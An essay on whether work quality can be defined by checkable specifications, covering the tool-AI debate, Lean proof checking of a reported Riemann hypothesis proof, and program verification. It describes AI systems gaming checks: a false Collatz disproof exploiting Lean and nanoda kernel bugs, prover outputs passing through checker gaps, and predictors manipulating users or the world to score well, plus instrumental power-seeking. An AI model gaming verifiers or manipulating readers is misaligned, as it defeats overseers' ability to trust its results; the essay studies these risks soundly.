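# Checkable Deliverables and Fitness for Purpose: Can the Quality of Work Be Defined Without Its Consequences?

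## Checking a deliverable and judging its effects

People judge a finished piece of work by examining it or by seeing what happens when somebody uses it. Suppose a client asks a mathematician for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a consultant for a plan that will raise a firm's sales by a tenth next year. The client can judge the proof by reading it, and nothing that happens afterwards will make it better or worse. But the client can read the plan closely and still not know whether it meets the request, because that depends on next year's sales, which somebody has to forecast or find out by trying the plan and waiting.

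Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, care about this contrast because many of their worries are about systems that pursue results in the world. If people could get valuable work from a system by asking only for deliverables like the proof, they might never need to give it a result to pursue.

### The check as a function

A *deliverable* is a finished piece of work that one party hands over to another, such as a proof, a program, a design or a report. A *specification* states the conditions that the deliverable must meet, and its author fixes it before anyone judges the deliverable. *Conformance* is the relation that holds when the deliverable meets those conditions. A deliverable is *intrinsically checkable* if a person or a machine can settle its conformance from the deliverable and the specification alone, without observing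 what happens in use. The procedure is then a function

check(s, x) = 1 if x conforms to s, and 0 otherwise,

where s is the specification and x the output. For the theorem about primes, s contains the statement, the axioms and the permitted rules of inference, and x is the proof. No state of the world appears between the brackets. The same s and x give the same answer today or in a century, whoever reads the proof and whatever they do with it.

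A Rubik's Cube is a smaller example. Let s be a scrambled position and a limit of 20 moves, and let x be a list of moves. A child could check x by counting the moves, making them, and seeing whether each face is a single color. Finding a good x is far harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, recounts in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position within 20. Work can therefore be easy to check even when it is very hard to do, which is much of the appeal of checkable deliverables.

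No such function exists for the sales plan as the client requested it. The natural test is whether sales rise by a tenth, but the result also depends on how customers and competitors behave, which nobody knows when the plan arrives. The client could instead specify a plan of at most ten pages, with a budget that adds up and a target for each region, all of which a reader can check. The plan might then meet every requirement while sales fall. *Fitness for purpose* is how well a deliverable does what its user needs in the conditions where they use it. Here, it depends on the firm and the market as well as the plan.

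A check can still use facts about the world if someone writes them into s. Suppose s contains a road map with a travel time for each stretch of road, and asks for a route of under forty minutes. We can check whether a route conforms by adding up its travel times. If a bridge on the route closed this morning, the route still conforms, but the driver will be late. The accuracy of the map is a domain assumption, a belief about the world that must be true for conformance to give the user what they want.

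A deliverable can consist entirely of text and still not be checkable. Yudkowsky imagines a system that prints a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can read every letter of the sequence, as they can with a proof, but they cannot confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as the system predicts, let alone that it will cure anyone.

### Verification and validation

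Engineers met this distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. Course slides from James Madison University credit Garvin (1984) with a list of rival views of quality, in which the user's view is fitness for purpose and the manufacturer's view is conformance to specifications. (Another entry on the list is the "transcendental" view: I know it when I see it.)

In software, the usual terms are *verification* and *validation*, and the usual authority is the software engineer Barry Boehm, who wrote about them in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and again in *IEEE Software* in 1984. Teaching slides from UC Irvine quote the 1984 definitions. Verification determines whether the products of one development phase meet the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation evaluates the software at the end of development to ensure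 that it complies with the software requirements. In the better-known informal version, to verify is to ask "Am I building the product right?" and to validate is to ask "Am I building the right product?"

The formal and informal versions do not quite agree. Whether something is the right product seems to depend on the people who will use it, but compliance with written requirements is one more comparison between a deliverable and a document, and could also take the form check(s, x) with an earlier s. Later usage has mostly followed the informal version. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) derives "verification" from the Latin *veritas*, truth, and ties it to what the specification states, and derives "validation" from *valere*, to be worth, and ties it to the system's operational goals. Jim Armstrong (2011), writing for systems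 engineers, treats comparing a module's code with its design document as verification, while validation relies on operational or field testing, which requires somebody to run the system and see how it responds.

Boehm's formal definition of verification, unlike the slogan, shows that the specification a programmer works from was itself somebody's deliverable, since each phase is checked against the one before it. One can check that specification against an earlier document, and that document against a still earlier one, but the series begins with a person who wanted something and had no document to compare it with.

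In practice, engineers have seldom relied on verification or validation alone. According to the National Academies, software practitioners in 1993 ran the two as a single effort called V&V. This is a reason for caution about any scheme that keeps verification and drops validation.

### Output-directed and world-directed objectives

The same distinction applies to the aims of whatever produces the work. An *output-directed objective* is an aim stated wholly in terms of properties of the output. A *world-directed objective* is an aim stated in terms of how the world turns out. Let w be a state of the world, and let U(w) be a number that scores it. The two kinds of aim are then

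- output-directed: find an x such that check(s, x) = 1;
- world-directed: choose the x that maximises E[U(w) | x], the expected score of the world given that the system outputs x.

Under a world-directed aim, x has value only through its effect on w. By that aim, a misleading report that moves w in the right direction is therefore better than an honest one that does not.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains why this alarms people. An agent that pursues a goal also has reason to pursue *instrumental goals*, which matter only because they help with something else. For example, someone who wants more blog subscribers has a reason to write an insightful post. Some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, gaining power and becoming more capable, help with nearly any aim. A system that aims to raise sales, for instance, can go on raising them if it stays switched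 on. The hope is that a system with only output-directed objectives would be a tool with no stake in the future, since the validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on whether the prover survives.

This reasoning has a gap, because training may produce a different objective from the one developers state. The same paper describes an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Similarly, developers who reward a system only when check(s, x) = 1 cannot conclude from this that the trained system aims at that and nothing else.

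The type of request also does not show whether a system is pursuing objectives of its own. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a text predictor that is given the opening words of "an excellent business plan" and writes the rest. If it does not choose its words to promote its own objectives, Carlsmith does not count it as an agentic planner, even though it outputs a plan. He also allows that a system that can only answer questions might be an agent. So a system can write a sales plan without having any aim concerning sales, or produce a valid proof as a means to something else.

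### The debate over tool AI

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, traces the term "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky developed the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk; the relevant part circulates as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the user free to ignore it.

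Karnofsky divided the work of such programs into two steps. In the first, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed data set. In the second, the agent takes that action, whereas the tool reports it to the user, along with its likely outcomes and some alternatives. Where programmers can separate the steps, they can have the program report the action instead of taking it. He thought it was a category error to describe the resulting program as "wanting" anything. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user deliberately.

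P can be a quantity in the world, such as travel time or sales, so this tool is broader than a system whose objective concerns only its output. A user could ask it for the sales plan, for example. Its safety depends on the reporting step having no objective beyond the report.

Yudkowsky attacked that step, arguing that someone has to define a good report and that the definition gets dangerous as it gets precise. He borrowed an example from an online commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate. Scoring the system on how good the outcome is would instead favour a false report whenever it led the patient to a better result. Scoring it on the patient's happiness would favour talking the patient into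 taking drugs. In each case the criterion covers what is on the screen, the people looking at it and the rest of the world, and telling the system to "just make suggestions" does not narrow it.

This objection is strong for advice and explanation, because a good explanation is one that a particular reader comes to understand, and the reader is part of w. The objection is much weaker for a proof of a fixed theorem, because check(s, x) does not depend on the reader's state of mind.

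The two also disagreed about what form advanced AI would take. Karnofsky thought tools should be the default way to picture it, since practically all software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval, as when a car changes its fuel mix without first suggesting the change to the driver. Events have favoured Yudkowsky on this point. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reports that by 2025 much research was going into making AI systems more agentic and able to plan further ahead.

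### Bounded tasks and disinterested predictors

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the tool idea a broader setting. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, with agents as only one kind of product among them. His leading example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, outputs another, and is done. Even if it drew on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, its goal would still be only to translate the passage it was given. Drexler notes that the argument that nearly all goals lead to self-preservation and similar subgoals applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. He includes theorem-proving systems among those that are not agents in the relevant sense.

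A system with a narrow goal can still have reason to use enormous resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The same applies to "Find a proof" if the search has no time limit. Drexler proposes bounding the task in scope and duration, and optimising the system for efficiency, so that planning beyond the task counts as waste. An objective that judges only the output, and not its effects on the world, therefore still needs a limit on effort.

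Drexler also has something to offer the client with the sales plan. Let V be the gain in sales and F the event that the firm follows the plan x, and suppose that a plan nobody follows gains nothing. Then

E[V | x] = P(F | x) × E[V | F, x].

Suppose a plan would gain a firm $10 million if the firm followed it. An honest summary persuades the firm half the time, and an exaggerated one nine times in ten. A system that optimises the expected gain scores $5 million for honesty and $9 million for exaggeration. Drexler would optimise only the gain on condition that the firm follows the advice. Both summaries then score $10 million, so exaggeration brings no advantage. This works as long as the wording affects sales only through the decision to follow the plan. If a boastful document also motivates the sales staff, the system again has a reason to exaggerate. But Drexler expects competition between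 developers to favour appealing advice over good advice.

Even where it works, the formula still includes V. The system no longer has a reason to manipulate the firm, but the firm still cannot tell whether the plan is any good by reading it. A proof offers both advantages, removing the reason to manipulate and letting the reader check the work on the page, but one can exist without the other.

The most developed recent version of the hope is a predictor that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of evidence. They call it disinterested because its training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of releasing a prediction are never used as a reward. They prove that, under assumptions about the training process and the rarity of dangerous predictors,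 training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm above a set threshold. The result does not cover honest mistakes or human misuse, and someone could still build the predictor into an agent.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the opposing case that a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are text. Even the goal of minimising future prediction error creates an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer users towards easier questions. It is hard to tell in advance whether a real system would respond to that incentive. As *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out, the training data contain no cases in which a prediction affected its own outcome, so the system could learn either to allow for such effects or to disregard them. Consequence-invariant training removes the direct reward for exploiting these effects,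 but it cannot by itself guarantee what the system learns.

Prediction has this problem because its score compares x with w, and a system can improve the match by changing either. Changing the world cannot make an invalid proof valid. This is the reason to consider checkable deliverables, and its strength depends on three questions. What does a result of 1 establish, when the check has compared x only with s? Does the judgement about consequences disappear, or does it move to whoever wrote s, who presumably chose this theorem or program for a reason? How much of the work that people value can take this form? If the answer is proofs and little else, the system might be very safe but unable to do the work most clients need.

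## What a proof checker certifies, and what mathematicians want besides

Reading a long proof does not always settle whether it is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and were 99 per cent certain that it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales wanted more certainty, so he set out to have a computer check every step. The check took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of code, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

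A program that does this kind of checking is called a *proof assistant*. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. More than 700 people have contributed to its mathematical library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

### From a statement to a verdict

A Lean user begins with a *formal statement*, a mathematical claim in a language that a computer can check. Here is a complete theorem, with its proof, that there is no largest whole number:

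```
theorem bigger (n : Nat) : ∃ m, n < m :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for every natural number n there exists an m such that n is less than m. The second line is the proof, which is a pair. Its first half is the number n + 1, and its second half is a theorem from Lean's library that n is less than n + 1, which proves that this choice of m satisfies the statement.

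These symbols have no meaning until someone defines them. In Lean, the natural numbers are the numbers you get by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1, and "n < m" is short for "n + 1 ≤ m". If a programmer had defined "<" as "differs from", the first line would look the same but state a different theorem.

The *kernel*, the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof, then compares the two lines. Lean treats a statement as a type, which describes a sort of object, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel puts n + 1 in place of m, so the second half of the pair must be evidence for "n < n + 1". It looks up the library theorem, which proves exactly that, and accepts the proof. If the user had offered n instead of n + 1, the second half would have had to be evidence for "n < n", and the kernel would have rejected the proof because the library theorem proves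 a different statement.

Hardly anyone writes large proofs at this level of detail. Lean's website displays a proof of Euler's four-square identity, an equation with eight variables, that consists of the single word "grind". Grind is an automatic procedure that searches for a proof and passes the full version to the kernel. The procedure may have faults, and so may a language model that writes proofs, but the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, which they think makes it well suited to AI.

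Finally, Lean accepts axioms without proof, three of which are standard. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets the user pick a member from any nonempty collection. The third makes related objects equal once the user has grouped them by that relation. All three are ordinary mathematics, but a user can declare further axioms, including the claim they want to prove, and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel accepts this proof because the claim follows from itself. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on. The list also shows whether the proof contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing argument. For the theorem above, the list is empty. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, reckoned that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

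So the s in check(s, x) consists of the statement, every definition it depends on, and the list of permitted axioms. The kernel uses all of these to check the proof, but it cannot check whether they express what anybody wanted.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... for suitable numbers s and extends to every complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Much of what mathematicians know about the spacing of prime numbers depends on where these zeros lie.

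Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, in 175,187 modules. No human can digest that much code, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. People had to read only a one-line definition in Mathlib, named RiemannHypothesis. It requires a complex number s to have real part 1/2 whenever the zeta function is zero at s, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer (−2, −4, −6 and so on). The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to return something everywhere.

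Even a line like this leaves room for mistakes. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write it in Lean is to let a, b and c range over the natural numbers, and the result compiles. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. (The definition of the Riemann hypothesis takes care of the same point by adding 1 to n before multiplying by −2.)

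Buzzard's slip is fairly safe, since nobody will ever prove a false statement with a sound checker. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove does more harm. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function mistakenly gave it no zeros, the Riemann hypothesis would be vacuously true in Lean, and the kernel would correctly accept a short proof of it.

This is why it mattered that Alpöge had not written the definition himself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement twenty months earlier. Their project also used the same family of functions to prove Dirichlet's classical theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions in Lean. That proof is evidence that the definitions are right, because known theorems tend to fail when the underlying definitions are wrong. In the 2025 forum discussion that Rute began, Elliot Glazer imagined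 a website where anyone could paste a proof of Mathlib's RiemannHypothesis into a text box and have it checked. He thought that people had by then scrutinised that statement thoroughly.

The formal statements of other famous theorems are harder to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, in a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions, those of the sporadic groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable, but it is strange to rely on a proof for evidence of what was proved. For the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, a proposed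 formal statement alone needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Of roughly 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code that October, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

### Checking the statement, then the proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the day after Alpöge's release. It certifies the statement and the proof separately.

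To check the statement, community members wrote a new file that imports only Mathlib and contains the Riemann hypothesis with "sorry" in place of a proof. They then used two independent tools to compare this file with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and the statements matched in both. Comparing only the visible text would not have been enough, because a library could copy Mathlib's line word for word but change the definition of the zeta function it uses. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also ruled this out by comparing the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files behind the proof with the official copies, which matched byte for byte (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). His list of the axioms used shows that Alpöge's five main theorems (the Riemann hypothesis and four others, including its analogue for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions)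 rely only on the three standard ones.

Lean source files are programs and can run code of their own while they compile. The communities therefore had the main checks run on an export, an inert list of definitions and proofs that cannot execute anything. It fills about 62 gigabytes, against about a third of a gigabyte for the file with the five bare statements and everything in Mathlib that they need. Some checkers went through the compiled modules one at a time instead. By the evening of November 20, Sutherland had these results:

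| Checker | What distinguishes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, module by module | The reference version | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | A separate kernel in the language Rust | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Carries a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
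| lean4lean | A kernel written in Lean itself | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them on a second run |

The remaining five had hit lean4lean's default step limit, and passed when Sutherland raised it. An older copy of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one construction in the proof. Real checkers thus have a third possible outcome besides 1 and 0, in which they could not finish or could not read the file. Counting that as a rejection would be a mistake, and counting it as a pass would be a worse one.

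The official kernel checks the export on a single thread, so it was slower than the other checkers. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, noted that Sutherland's run was still unfinished on November 22. By then the communities had listed the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, presumably based on someone else's run. This matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every module separately.

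### What the verdict depends on

The kernel checked the proof against the statement, and the proof fits. Very little about Alpöge or Claude affects that result. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge cheerfully admits that the Lean code is "full of garbage" and that much of it may turn out to be unnecessary. He also told people that the argument ran to 250,000 pages, then later explained that he was joking. Neither remark changes the result, nor would a discovery that Claude had been trying to deceive him.

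The verdict depends on whether Mathlib's definition matches what Riemann meant. This match is called *faithfulness*, and no program can settle it, because only the definition is a formal object. What Riemann meant is an idea that mathematicians share and write down in ordinary language. They are very good at recognising that idea in a definition that is one line long and uses a function they have studied for over a century.

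A proof check in Lean also depends on the consistency of Lean's logic, since a contradiction there would let anyone prove anything. Hales offers some reassurance by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. The paper translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets. A contradiction in standard set theory would therefore carry over to the type theory, and a contradiction in that version of the type theory would carry over to the extended set theory. This is about as much reassurance as anyone can ask for, and mathematicians have accepted that since 1931, when Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

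It also depends on the checker being a correct program. The check in the formula is a mathematical function, but people run software that is supposed to compute it. In the summer of 2026, the software failed to compute the function correctly.

### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove it. The file contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's official kernel accepted the file, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker.

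The file exploited a bug in the kernel and did not disprove anything. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes what happened. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. They were surprised that the false proof also got past nanoda, which did not share the kernel's bug. The proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which another contributor had reported and its maintainers had fixed only the week before.

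Independent kernels are supposed to prevent this. Lean (2026), a set of slides from June of that year, recommends them because disagreement between them exposes faults that neither would reveal alone. This reasoning is sound for honest mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a million false proofs, and their faults are independent. A false proof written by accident then gets past both about one time in a trillion. That figure doesn't apply to someone who is looking for a false proof that passes, because they aren't picking proofs at random. They need only one false proof that both checkers accept, however rare such proofs are, and an AI system can search for a long time.

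Training a system on the checker's verdict sets up a search of this sort, whether or not anyone intends it. In the forum discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss recalled a case from April 2025. Wang Jingting had noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a theorem-proving model, were false and passed only because an old release of Lean let certain unfinished proofs through without a warning. The list of axioms would have shown the gap. Nothing in this suggests that the model planned to cheat, and such proofs can arise without a plan. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit faults in Lean without being asked, but that powerful models have become very good at finding such faults, in Lean and in other proof assistants. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions Isabelle, an older system, among the many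 with similar histories.

After July, Lean (2026) used the notes to the repaired release to urge people who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda too, and to promise more testing and more independent checkers. By early December, a public site for comparing checkers had 36 of them. Lean's developers also simplified its logic to make checkers easier to write. Joachim Breitner built con-leche, a checker whose formal proof of correctness covers the program as well as the logic. If set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

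Con-leche's own proof has to be checked by some other program, which then needs checking too. This regress does get less worrying as it continues, though. Breitner wrote con-leche before anyone outside Anthropic had seen Alpöge's proof, and a fault that let through 17 million lines about the zeta function would have to be present in the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche at once. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at about zero. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on the wider question of whether, within a year, a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. The Collatz file would not have counted, because anyone who reviewed it, Claude included, could see the cheat in it.

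### Good of its kind and good for something

Suppose, then, that the proof is correct. Is it a good proof?

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in "Good and Evil" (1956) that the word "good" behaves like "big" and unlike "red". A red car is both a car and red, and someone who does not know what cars are can still see its colour. But a big flea is big only for a flea. Geach thought that things are likewise good only as members of a kind, such as knives or clocks, and that the kind supplies the standard. Someone who does not know what hygrometers are for does not really know what a good one would be.

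In *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished several uses of "good" that Geach's point leaves together, two of which matter here. A hammer is good of its kind if it serves the usual purpose of hammers well. It is good for something if it helps with an end that somebody has. A hammer that is good of its kind is no use to someone who only has screws to drive, and a broken hammer may still be good for holding a door open.

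A proof can be correct without making anyone better off, as the proof of the trivial fact that there is no largest number shows. It is harder to say whether Alpöge's proof is good of its kind, because that depends on what proofs are for. Mathematicians call some correct proofs ugly and look for new proofs of theorems they have known for centuries. This suggests that they want a proof to do more than establish that a statement is true, since every correct proof does that equally well.

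The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that proofs both confer the highest degree of certainty and impart understanding. By that standard, 17 million lines of proof that nobody can read provide certainty but no understanding. It seems better to treat a certificate and an explanation as two different deliverables. This explains why nobody had much reason to separate them before, because a human had to understand an argument in order to write it down, and so both arrived in the same document. It also means that any fault lies in the request, since a person who asks for a proof in Lean and gets one has no grounds to complain about the proof.

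### Understanding as the aim

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought they often misdescribe their work as the production of theorems. His first example was the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. He wrote that the controversy over the proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

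Thurston also listed ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and a rule for manipulating symbols. A logician can show that the definitions agree, and a kernel uses only the formal one. But a student who has only the formal definition is missing something that a working mathematician has.

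As a young man, Thurston proved theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) faster than other mathematicians could understand them. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and some had the impression that he would leave little to prove. He blamed this partly on how he had written up the results, which gave outsiders little help. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he proved fewer theorems and put much more effort into the background that others would need.

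In September 2026, twenty-five Fields medallists applied much the same view to AI companies in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The medallists accepted that such systems solve major problems. But they objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They said understanding takes time and depends on people talking to each other.

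Mint (2026) quotes Alpöge's admission that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He had pointed Claude towards the approach, but near the end he could no longer keep up with it.

The people who build formal libraries also want more than correctness. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are sympathetic to putting the whole subject into a form that computers can check. But they expect that a rushed attempt would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. A rushed library would still compile, so their worry cannot be that its proofs would be wrong.

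A specification might try to capture understanding by limiting a proof's length, which a computer can check by counting lines. But a shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. Hales mentions a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that its makers cut from 500,000 lines to 200,000, which makes it easier to store and maintain but may not make it easier to understand. The shortest proof on Lean's website is the word "grind", which doesn't show why the identity it proves holds. The specification could instead require that an expert be able to follow the argument and explain it to a colleague. This is closer to what mathematicians want, but whether a proof passed would depend on the expert, the time available and what other people had already written.

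The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, announced in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026) that each submission must come with a video in which an author explains the work. A valid proof used to be decent evidence that its author understood it. The committee thinks that AI has weakened that evidence, so it now asks for the explanation separately. Anyone can confirm that a video exists, but viewers have to judge whether it explains anything.

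### The value of an unread proof

An unread proof still has value. Hales differs from Thurston in what he values about mathematics, citing its consistency and its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilisation. A person who relies on a theorem needs it to be true but usually does not need to know why it is true.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good case, because so many results begin by assuming it or its generalisations. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number n is prime. It works by trying a series of smaller numbers, each of which may expose n as composite. If the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, as Eric Bach later showed, one need only try the numbers up to

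2 (ln n)²,

which comes to about 106,000 for a number of a hundred digits. Without the hypothesis, a composite number might in principle have survived all those trials. Alpöge's library covers Dirichlet L-functions, so the guarantee is now unconditional. No programmer had to change a line of code, and nobody had to understand the proof. The practical gain here is small, since mathematicians have had another fast test with an unconditional guarantee since 2002. But the same thing happened on the same day to every theorem whose only unproved assumption was this one.

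A second reply is that understanding may come later. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind makes it in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb. He does not think it is necessarily a defect if many mathematicians have to work together to interpret what an AI system produces.

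The first days after Alpöge's release give him some support. unwire.hk reported that by November 22 Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already put out a draft explaining the mathematical methods in the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians, none of which a kernel can supply.

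Nguyen's reply is weaker on who will do the interpreting. Mathematicians can study a checked proof without worrying that it will turn out to be wrong, but they still need the time and a reason to spend years on a problem whose answer they already have. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that they may move to other problems. But his theorems did not come with machines that could help explain them, and it is too early to know how much difference such machines make.

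How much the delay matters depends on what someone wants to do with the theorem. The programmer with a primality test can use it today. But a mathematician may want to extend it, and Alpöge's result does not carry over automatically to the wider classes of L-functions for which people conjecture the same thing. To see whether the argument extends to them, the mathematician needs to know which steps depend on special features of the Dirichlet case, and the kernel's acceptance of all 175,187 modules does not show that.

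## What verified code has been shown to do

A programmer who relies on a proved theorem can still write a faulty program, but it is also possible to prove theorems about the program itself. The formal statement then describes what the program does, and a kernel checks the proof as it would check one about prime numbers.

### Preconditions and postconditions

The classic form for such a statement is the *Hoare triple*, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969:

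{P} C {Q}

In a Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, C is a program, P is a condition on the state before it runs (the *precondition*), and Q is a condition on the state afterwards (the *postcondition*). The triple is true if, whenever C starts with P true and stops, Q is true at the end. A program that never stops satisfies every triple, so people usually also want a proof that the program stops.

Here is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

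```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

Let P be "n is a whole number and at least 0", and let Q be "s = n(n + 1)/2". A tester would run the program with n = 0, 1, 10 and perhaps a million, and compare the answers with the formula. Someone writing a proof looks instead for an *invariant*, a condition that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. In this case it is that s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. It holds at the start, when s and i are both 0. If it holds before one pass through the loop, the pass raises i by one and adds the new i to s, which makes s equal to

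i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.

This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i, so the invariant still holds. Each pass reduces n − i by one, so the loop eventually stops, when i is no longer less than n. Since i never exceeds n, it then equals n, which gives Q. None of these steps depends on the value of n, so a few lines of argument cover infinitely many inputs.

They do assume that s can be arbitrarily large. Many languages store a whole number in 64 bits, with a maximum of about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. If n is five billion, the sum is about 1.25 × 10¹⁹ and the program returns the wrong answer, an error that tests up to n = one million would not reveal. A triple for the real machine needs a stricter precondition, such as "n is at most four billion", and doesn't cover larger inputs.

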